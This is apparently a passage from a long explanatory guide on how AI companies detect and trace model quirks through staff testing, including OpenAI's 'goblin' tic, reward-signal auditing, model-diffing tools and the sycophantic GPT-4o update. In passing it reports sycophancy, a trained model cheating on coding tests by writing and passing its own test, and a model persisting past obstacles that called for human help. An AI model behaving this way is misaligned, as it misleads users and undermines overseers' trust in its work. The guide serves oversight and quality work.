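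A company can counter habituation by bringing in people who haven't used the model yet. Some of the best evidence for this comes from medical device factories. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) describes a study of 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration. Inspection results predicted later recalls well only when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The researchers estimated that rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year and would add $800,000 in travel costs.

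They suspected that plants relaxed their standards once managers knew the investigator. A model has no such relationship with its testers, so rotating testers may help less at an AI company.

Rotation also uses up testers, because each person can see a model for the first time only once. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees are looking for a one-in-10,000 fault and report one in ten of the cases they see. If the company holds 800 of them back for later snapshots, its chance of getting a report in the first ten days falls from 86% to 33%. If it holds back only 50, the chance is still 85%, so a reserve of 50 for each major snapshot seems reasonable. New employees who have used a competitor's model would be especially useful, because they are less likely to have the blind spots that Harrison warned about.

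### A moving baseline

Even attentive employees will miss a slow change if they compare each snapshot only with the last one. Suppose a model uses a word in 0.1% of its answers, and each of the next eight snapshots uses it 20% more often than the one before. No single increase is likely to attract attention, but together they multiply the rate by about 4.3 (1.2⁸), to 0.43% of answers.

Engineers have the same difficulty. By the formula for comparing two rates, they would need about 431,000 answers from each version to detect the first 20% step, but only about 3,800 to detect the difference between the original snapshot and the eighth.

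Anthropic said that three of the four recurring complaints about early versions of Mythos Preview, including "context anxiety" and invented requests, were similar to what it had seen in previous models. This comparison helps someone decide whether the new model is worse than the old one, and staff were clearly still reporting these faults. But a fault can persist indefinitely if people treat "no worse than before" as a reason to do nothing about it.

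The obvious remedy is a blind comparison with a much older snapshot. Testers see two answers to the same request, one from the new model and one from a model six months older, in random order and without labels. They choose the better answer and note anything odd in either. If a quirk leads testers to prefer the older model's answer 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. At two minutes each, the comparisons take 26 hours, which is little work for a large company, though keeping the old model running may cost more than the testers' time.

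The comparison may not stay blind, because testers can recognize a model by the tics they are supposed to judge. Asking them to guess which answer came from the newer model would show how often this happens. The newer model will also win many comparisons because it is more capable, even if its style is irritating. Testers should therefore include some requests that both models can handle easily. Some habits, such as a tendency to end conversations early, need a different test because they can't be detected from a single answer.

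### Jokes and workarounds

Some quirks are entertaining, and OpenAI found the goblins funny at first. An employee who posts an amusing answer in a chat channel may feel no need to file a report, because they have already told colleagues about the quirk. The post at least leaves a record. Dull faults are less likely to leave one, because hardly anyone will share, for example, a code comment that mentions details its readers don't have.

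A dated log of quirks can turn staff jokes about them into usable evidence. Each entry would record the date, the model snapshot, the request and the exact answer, and somebody would add examples from the chat channels. Months later, a tester who feels that the model has always talked this way could look up when the habit began. The log takes regular work to maintain, and most entries won't lead to a useful finding.

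It will also change what its readers notice. Once employees read that "wedge" is a tic, they will notice it more often, so a surge of reports after the entry doesn't mean that the word has become more common. What later happened to "delve" suggests how strong this effect can be. Yakura and colleagues found that its use in science and technology podcasts eventually fell to about 15% below the expected level, around the time that people began to recognize it as an AI word. The downturn also coincided with the free release of GPT-4o, so wider use of that newer model may have contributed.

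Workarounds are harder to see. Employees who disliked Mythos Preview's dense technical prose could ask for something plainer, and Anthropic found that such instructions worked. The model wrote that it could usually fix the problem on request, "but the default keeps snapping back." An employee tired of repeating the request can put it in a file of standing instructions and stop seeing the dense prose, but a new customer without such a file would still get it.

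A company can ask some employees to switch off their personal instructions for a week with each major snapshot, though this will annoy them and slow some of their work. With permission, the company could also collect the lines that employees most often add to their instructions. If 200 employees have independently told the model to stop using a phrase, those instructions are in effect 200 unreported complaints. Because these instructions may contain private details, employees should be able to remove anything they don't want to share.

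### Normalization of deviance

The best-known study of how an organization came to accept a fault also involves a workaround that seemed to succeed. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

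The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the disaster came from a mistake, not misconduct. Many people had blamed managers for knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*. But the records showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently.

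Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings during a flight, so they examined the boosters afterward, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. One fix was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture gradually lead people to treat departures from a standard as ordinary. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that groups within NASA kept knowledge to themselves, and that people minimized or explained away unwelcome test results.

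Parts of this account fit an AI company well. If three models ship with a harmless quirk and nothing bad happens, a fourth with the same quirk will be easier to approve. Knowledge of a quirk may also be scattered across teams, so that one jokes about it while another has already measured it.

The comparison with NASA's O-rings is strained for a model's verbal tic, which breaks no rule and kills nobody. NASA's engineers investigated the O-rings repeatedly, and the organization judged the risk acceptable, whereas often nobody makes any judgment about a tic. People just get used to it, and habituation explains that without a theory of organizations.

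The theory fits better when a company has a written standard and accepts departures from it. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, for instance, so each tolerated increase in flattery would be deviance in Vaughan's sense. It also fits faults that are usually harmless but occasionally serious. Anthropic reported that the behavior staff mentioned most in the final version of Mythos Preview was persisting with a task despite obstacles that called for human help. If this usually ends well, employees may come to see it as diligence.

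One disaster can't show how often organizations accept a fault without coming to harm. Investigators reached similar conclusions about the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but that case involved the same agency, and people studied it because it too had ended in disaster.

For faults of this kind, a company can use waivers that expire. A waiver would record the fault, how common it is, why the company is accepting it and who is responsible. After 90 days or at the next model, whichever comes first, someone would have to measure the fault again and either fix it or argue for another waiver. This makes it harder to accept a fault by default. However, waivers add meetings and might delay a release, and managers may start renewing them without reading them. Requiring a waiver for every odd word would make that more likely, so waivers are best kept for behavior that violates a written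 standard.

### Pride in the product

People can overvalue a product because they worked on it. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 participants either an unassembled storage box or an identical finished one. Those who built the box offered an average of $0.78 to keep it, 63% more than the $0.48 offered by those who only inspected it.

In a second experiment, people who folded paper frogs and cranes valued their own amateur work almost as highly as outsiders valued expert work. The builders offered $0.23 for their own objects, while outsiders offered $0.05 for the same objects and $0.27 for ones made by experienced folders. In a small follow-up with 14 students, builders also expected others to agree with them. This result is more worrying for product testing, because a proud developer may sincerely believe that customers will like a quirk.

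It is unclear how well this applies to AI, because the participants were mostly students bidding small sums for things they had made in a few minutes. Most of a company's employees didn't train the model, and the effect should be weaker among them than among those who did. Norton and colleagues also found that the effect faded when people took their work apart or failed to finish it. A team might therefore be less attached to a model while training it than just after finishing it, which would make pride strongest shortly before launch.

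Blind comparison helps here too, as long as the developers can't recognize their own model. A simpler precaution is to let people outside the training team decide whether a reported quirk matters. They will sometimes object to behavior the developers intended, and the developers will have to spend time explaining why they intended it.

### Reluctance to speak up

An employee may recognize a fault, dislike it and still not report it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. About a third mentioned problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, probably the category closest to a product fault.

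Many gave more than one reason for staying silent. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment. Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. One man at an electronics firm said that a system didn't work as it should, that all his colleagues were frustrated, and that "nobody in Texas is responding".

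The sample was small, and all 40 participants were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study of this subject. Their concerns were also often more sensitive than a complaint about a chatbot's vocabulary. Reporting that a model overuses "wedge" is unlikely to damage anyone's career, but it is harder to do two days before a launch, when it might mean more work for tired colleagues. It is harder still for someone who has seen managers overrule other testers.

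Time pressure can also narrow what people look for. Anthropic later concluded that the short window for the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". The people involved were specialists whose job was to find problems. Employees busy with their own work may set an even higher bar for what they report.

Anonymous reporting would address staff's fears of being labeled, damaging relationships or being punished, but not their belief that reporting is useless. It could even strengthen that belief, because nobody can write back to thank an anonymous reporter or explain what happened. A company could instead tell all staff the outcome of every report, including the reports it decided to ignore.

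Anonymity also makes faults harder to investigate. An engineer can't ask the reporter what happened next, and a transcript of someone's work may identify them anyway. A form that removes the name but automatically records the build and settings would preserve some evidence. For most verbal tics, a quick report under the employee's name is probably better. Anonymous reports are more useful for faults that would embarrass a colleague or delay a release.

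### Enthusiasm

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and overrate a new model. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found a real contribution that was "smaller or differently shaped" than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved credit once investigators reconstructed the full sequence of events.

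The company acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so its review would have missed any contribution that employees dismissed but that later proved important. Some correction was also to be expected, because the size of a research contribution becomes clearer with time. The episode therefore shows that early excitement can be mistaken, but not that staff generally overrate new models.

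A small survey suggests the same. Of 18 people asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Such discussions might have corrected a misunderstanding, though employees could also have lowered their estimates because they sensed what the questioner expected.

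Someone excited after watching a model solve a hard problem may forgive a good deal of bad prose and check the model's work less carefully. Before accepting a claim about what the model achieved, a company can require the full history of the project, showing who proposed the idea, who rejected the alternatives and who checked the result. This takes experienced researchers hours for each claim. They should also examine a random sample of sessions in which nobody reported anything remarkable, so that they don't look only for exaggeration.

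## Tracing a reported quirk to its cause

A report of a quirk starts as one person's impression of one answer. Before engineers can remove the quirk, they need to know whether it repeats, how common it is and what in the training produced it. The work has nine steps:

1. Save the odd answer with its build and the full prompt.
2. Look for repeats by sending the same request again and searching other conversations.
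3. Define a count, such as the share of answers that contain a certain word.
4. Compare the count across versions of the model.
5. Split the count by setting, such as personality, language or product.
6. Search the training signals for anything that rewarded the behavior.
7. Test the explanation with a prediction that could turn out wrong.
8. Fix the cause, or limit its effects until someone can.
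9. Keep the count as a standing test for later models.

Many reports will end at the second step because nobody can find another case. The investigation of the goblin habit in OpenAI's models went much further, and the company's April 2026 account covers most of these steps.

### What a report form should ask

An engineer who can't reproduce an answer has only what the reporter saved. The form should therefore attach the whole conversation and automatically record the snapshot, system prompt, settings, feature flags and server. It should also include the employee's standing instructions. In a comment on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outsider's attempt to reproduce the habit, one user wrote that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and tiny hats every other turn. The user had asked for a wry sense of humor in the instructions and had told the model the goblins were welcome. An engineer who sent the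 same question without the humor instruction or the encouragement might not have seen any goblins.

The employee needs to answer only a few questions:

- Which words in the answer seem odd, and why?
- What would a good answer have looked like?
- Have you seen this before, and roughly how often?
- Did it cost you time or do any damage?
- May engineers read the whole conversation?

Only the first question on the form should be required, because a long form discourages reports. It asks for particular words from the answer because people tend to report an interpretation. "Too chummy" may be accurate, but engineers need a phrase they can search for, such as "little goblin."

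Whoever sorts the reports should consider how much damage a single case could do and how many different people have complained. One report of deleted files deserves a same-day investigation, but one report of the model mentioning a goblin can wait until there is a second report. Duplicate reports are worth merging as long as the merged entry keeps the number of reporters, because complaints from ten people are much better evidence than ten complaints from the same person.

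A company may need to tell outsiders about serious misbehavior before it knows the cause. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Pearl (2026) writes in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI wants to publish its reports sooner, even if it has not explained or fixed the behavior.

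### Turning an impression into a count

The goblin investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity is hard to count, so OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics, including the two its safety researcher had suggested. It found the 175% rise in "goblin" and the 52% rise in "gremlin".

Counting a word is easy, but the total includes legitimate uses. When OpenAI later searched its training data for similar tics, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If "frog" appeared in 0.2% of answers and one in 20 of those uses were a tic, a doubling of the tic would raise the total by only 5%. The doubling would be obvious if engineers excluded answers to questions about animals or fantasy, which they could do by having an AI judge sort the answers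 and checking a sample by hand.

Investigators also have to count the quirk in the kind of conversation where people noticed it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests in which several GPT models answered short questions, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The piece takes this as evidence against human-feedback training as the cause and leans toward the idea that programming work brought the habit out.

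Meanwhile Arena, a site where people compare models on their own requests, counted creature words in its traffic and confirmed the rise. OpenAI then traced the habit to a training reward. The short questions hadn't revealed it because it consisted mainly of metaphors in ordinary answers, and naming an animal doesn't require a metaphor. Ten answers are also far too few to find a word that appears in less than 1% of answers.

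### Comparing versions and settings

In November, OpenAI did not find the number of goblin mentions especially alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed a much larger increase in GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. OpenAI compared goblin mentions under each personality with those in GPT-5.2.

| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | New rate as a multiple of the old |
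|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | Up 3,881% | About 40 |
| Quirky | Up 737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | Up 265% | 3.7 |
| Default | Up 64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Down | Below 1 |

The Nerdy prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. The 78-fold difference between Nerdy and other responses follows from Nerdy's 2.5% share of responses and 66.7% share of goblin mentions. If R is the total number of responses and G the total number of goblin mentions, the rates per response are:

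with Nerdy: 0.667G / 0.025R = 26.7 × G/R

without Nerdy: 0.333G / 0.975R = 0.342 × G/R

Dividing the first by the second gives about 78. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been more evenly spread if the model had picked up an internet trend.

A split like this can mislead if different settings attract different users. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, for example, which might explain a factor of two, though hardly a factor of 78. Engineers can rule this out by sending the same requests to the model with and without the personality's prompt.

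The prompt's request for playful language explains some of the concentration. But a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt, and the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying the habit.

### Searching the training signals

During reinforcement learning, a model often answers the same task several times, so investigators can fairly compare answers that contain a suspicious word with answers to the same task that don't. OpenAI used Codex to make this comparison, and the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without either word.

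A reward signal with no bias toward the creature words would score them higher in about half the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature words scoring higher in 16. If the datasets are independent, a result that lopsided would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. Still, engineers who examine dozens of reward signals or thousands of words will find a few suspicious ones by luck.

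The 76.2% also doesn't show whether the signal favored the words themselves or a playful style that often included them. To find out, engineers could replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and score them again. If the scores hardly fell, the signal was rewarding playfulness in general, and the model could still develop a different playful tic after engineers deleted goblins from the training data.

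### Testing the explanation

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't directly explain why the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI suspected that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to others during training. If so, mentions without the prompt should have risen along with mentions under it. OpenAI tracked both during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had gone from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it would have gone from about 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

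The released models fit this explanation less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under the default personality. These figures compare released models, while the earlier comparison followed samples during training, so the two measure different things. Other rewards may also have discouraged the word in ordinary answers. OpenAI didn't explain the difference.

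GPT-5.5 provided a further check because OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Goblins and gremlins still appeared more often in its responses than in GPT-5.4's, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. The cause of the increase was therefore already in the trained model.

OpenAI attributes the quirk to a feedback loop in training. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model learned to mention them more often. Engineers then used some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on example responses, and the next batch of answers mentioned goblins even more. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

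Experiments on small models suggest that the reused data may have been essential. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training used only a persona prompt, such as one describing a competitive person, they mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others. The habit was similarly confined to the training prompt when that prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy personality.

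Training under a persona prompt, by itself, led to almost no goblins under other prompts. The result changed if the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt. After that first stage alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, and further training under a persona prompt raised the figure to 68.0%.

If OpenAI's much larger models work the same way, a reward limited to Nerdy might have had little effect elsewhere until OpenAI reused answers mentioning goblins in general training. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples, while OpenAI's models first learned it through a reward.

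### What staff use contributed

After GPT-5.1's release, users' complaints prompted a check for overfamiliar language. The check might well have left out goblins if an OpenAI safety researcher hadn't asked to include them. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly at that point, although it thinks the habit may have started earlier.

The evidence for the link to the Nerdy personality also came from public traffic. Staff conversations could have revealed the link only if enough employees had chosen that personality, and people testing a model for work have little reason to choose it.

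Employees noticed the goblins much faster with GPT-5.5, as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The word was already notorious inside the company, which made it easier to spot. This is good evidence that staff can recognize a known habit when it returns, but weaker evidence that they would notice an unfamiliar one so quickly. They still noticed too late for a proper fix, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

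The most harmful part of the investigation was probably the delay between the first count and the split by personality. In November, OpenAI already knew which words to look for and could count them. Comparing personalities at that point might have exposed the cause before GPT-5.5's training began, although the habit may have been less concentrated then. When a count rises sharply, it makes sense to split it by setting right away, even if the behavior seems harmless.

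### Fixing by instruction or by retraining

OpenAI used both kinds of fix. In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. It also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature that isn't clearly relevant to the request.

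An instruction takes effect as soon as the company releases it and is easy to withdraw. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the goblin lines from their own copies. But an instruction works only in products that include it. Arena ran GPT-5.5 without one, and mentions of the creatures appeared in its traffic.

Instructions may also fail to override what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. An instruction to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the model before training. In another experiment, a model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test and passing it. It cheated in 41.8% of answers with no system prompt and 53.6% with an instruction not to cheat. A verbal tic may be easier to suppress than these behaviors, but the results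 are a reason to measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

Adding instructions can also change behavior unintentionally, as Anthropic's word limit did in Claude Code. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that GPT-5.5, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The Codex prompt is long, so its goblin ban may not have caused the change.

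Retraining can remove the cause, but it takes longer and depends on having found the right one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of retraining a small open model. They first planted a goblin habit by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts in the supervised data. They then edited the preference data, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers, so that for 5% of the prompts the preferred answer mentioned goblins and the other did not. After that, about half of the model's answers to one set of test prompts discussed goblins.

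Bhalla and colleagues repeated the preference training with four different corrections:

- Token filtering removes the words that express the habit from what the model learns.
- Reward shaping subtracts points from an answer according to how strongly it shows the habit.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the habit during training and removes it afterward, so the model has less need to learn the habit as its normal behavior.
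- Activation steering artificially increases the habit during training by altering the model's internal activity, with a similar aim.

The corrections greatly reduced the planted habits. Token filtering worked less well on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which no short list of words can capture. It should work better on a habit of mentioning goblins, but it is a poor choice for sycophancy or a cool tone.

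Zhao and colleagues tried to stop a habit from spreading without removing it. During training, they penalized the model when its answers without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. In one small model that learned the goblin habit under a generic prompt, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A company that wanted to keep a playful personality could use a similar penalty to protect its default one.

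A sensible approach is to use an instruction for the model about to launch and retraining for the next one. Engineers should then run the standing test with and without the instruction, because a low count with the instruction doesn't show that the retraining worked.

The standing test should use the same requests for each model and include the settings where the habit was strongest. It should also count related words, because a model that has stopped mentioning goblins may start mentioning gnomes. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new evaluations from more serious failures it had seen in internal use.

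### Naming differences automatically

The goblin count depended on someone suggesting the word. Several newer systems look for differences without a suggestion. They give two models the same requests and have another model describe how the answers differ.

An early example, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), had a language model read answers from two models, a few pairs at a time, and propose scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two AI judges then read each pair in both orders and decided which answer was further along each scale. The system discarded scales on which the judges agreed too little or the two models hardly differed. It then looked for new scales in the pairs where it still couldn't tell which model had written which answer.

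Dunlap and colleagues tried this on public conversations that compared Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They described Llama as friendlier, funnier and less likely to comment on ethics. Using the scales, they identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between the judges was moderate, at about 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

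The scales predicted which answer users preferred only 61% of the time. A ready-made list of ten common differences predicted preferences about as well, although it identified the model only 72% of the time. Finding what makes a model distinctive is therefore easier than finding what people like or dislike about it.

VibeCheck also rediscovered most of the differences that 200 human readers had found between answers by people and by ChatGPT. It missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts and to stick too literally to the question. Dunlap and colleagues attributed these misses to GPT-4o, which proposed the scales, because GPT models have the same weaknesses. A company that uses its own model to look for differences may have this problem too, since the model may share the habit it is supposed to find.

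Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two newer methods on 1,000 real user requests and checked the results on another 500. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then groups and summarizes those that recur. The second, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts. One model reads both sets of answers, and the method looks for features that appear more often in one set.

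Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including more tables in the preview release. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the difference in tables with a count, finding them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The language model described the difference as using tables to organize information. The feature method identified vertical bars and hyphens, a description that is harder to understand but easier to turn into a count.

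Some of the reported differences were less reliable. Researchers had trained one model to assume its user was a woman, and the language-model method reported that this model invented more facts than the original did. On the new requests, this description applied to 26.5% of pairs but pointed to the wrong model in 28% of those. Neither method found the assumption about gender. Few of the requests gave the model a chance to reveal it, and the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues could measure how often a reported difference was correct, but not how many real differences the methods missed.

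These comparisons could easily miss a goblin habit. If "goblin" appeared in 0.275% of answers, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about three with the word, probably too few to form a group. With the Nerdy personality, whose rate was about 27 times the average, a sample of the same size would contain about 73. Engineers should therefore run the comparisons separately for each personality and product, even though that multiplies the number of comparisons.

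A company can also search for conversations that went badly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood worsens, then check whether the model did anything wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, the model annoyed the user by ending eight consecutive messages with the same offer to do more, though each offer was harmless on its own.

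The judges also recovered known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. This is a useful check, but to show they can replace human suspicion, the judges would have to find differences nobody knew about. Sheahan found that more capable judges caught more real problems while avoiding false alarms, but gave no absolute error rates. The method would probably have been slow to find goblins while people still thought they were charming.

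Engineers can look for unwanted habits before training. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that were more common in the preferred answers of a training dataset than in the rejected ones. They predicted that training would make those concepts more common in the model's answers. Across groups of related features, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For particular kinds of request, the figure fell to 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. A habit that training rewards only in a rare setting, as OpenAI's training did, is likely to be harder to predict.

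## Deciding whether a tester's unease should stop a launch

Engineers won't always find a quirk's cause, or even a way to count it, before the planned launch date. Someone then has to decide whether a tester's unease is reason enough to delay the launch. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### How the update reached the public

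The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

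Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said after its vibe check that HH felt off.

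OpenAI's managers had to choose between good test results and what the company called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched because of the A/B results. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

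OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback didn't solve the whole problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The moving-baseline problem applies here too, because anyone who had judged HH by comparing it with GG would have seen only the latest increase in flattery.

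### What the testers noticed

OpenAI and the Times disagree about how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

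A member of the Model Behavior team was more specific, telling the Times that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

Both accounts could be true if people discussed sycophancy in the channel but nobody raised it as a formal objection to the launch, or if the accounts describe different testers. OpenAI published its account within a week of the rollback and had access to all the records, but it had a reputation to protect. The Times had several sources, some of them anonymous, who were recalling events after users' families had begun to sue. Neither published the messages, so readers can't tell who is right.

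The decision to launch HH looks worse if the testers had complained specifically of excessive praise than if they could say only that something was off, which would have given managers little to investigate. With the specific complaint, someone could have given HH and an older version the same 200 bad business ideas and counted how often each approved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the idea of testing for it wasn't new.

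Warnings had come from outside too. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

### Why the A/B test was weak evidence

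Users give thumbs-ups to flattery as well as to good answers. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used them as a measure in the A/B test. The users in that test came from the same population whose ratings had helped train the model.

Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. In an A/B test, the same person always does both. A company could correct for this by asking someone else to grade a sample of the answers, since that person has no reason to enjoy praise for the requester's ideas.

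Daily return rates have the same weakness. By April 2025 they had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. But people who train model behavior at several companies told Lambert that they did not think about keeping users at all, and he attributes the episode to error rather than malice. Both reports may be accurate, because researchers can train a model without thinking about return rates and managers can then use those rates to choose among the finished versions.

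### The argument over who should have won

Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. Lambert agreed that OpenAI got "too deep in the data". He cited Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because a company is measuring the wrong thing.

Critics can also object to OpenAI's remedy. According to the Times, OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Such tests are useful, but they wouldn't have caught the next fault nobody had named. OpenAI also promised to test more of its Model Spec, but even a test for every rule would have missed the goblins, because no rule mentioned them. If expert testers exist to catch what the tests leave out, good test results are a poor reason to overrule them.

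The best defense of OpenAI's decision is that testers' unease is common and hard to check. Lambert, who is otherwise critical, says that odd models turn up all the time and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it because it behaved oddly and invented facts, yet its faults were minor compared with those of OpenAI's update. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements in favor of the update. Lambert also wonders whether the update was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

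People also tend to dislike change, including change for the better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Testers who had grown fond of the old model might have felt the same unease, and a veto would have let them block an improvement.

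Hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than they are. The public knows about their doubts over HH because HH failed. No company has published a list of the updates that made its testers uneasy and then turned out fine. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether unease predicts a bad launch or is just as common before good ones.

### Putting numbers on unease

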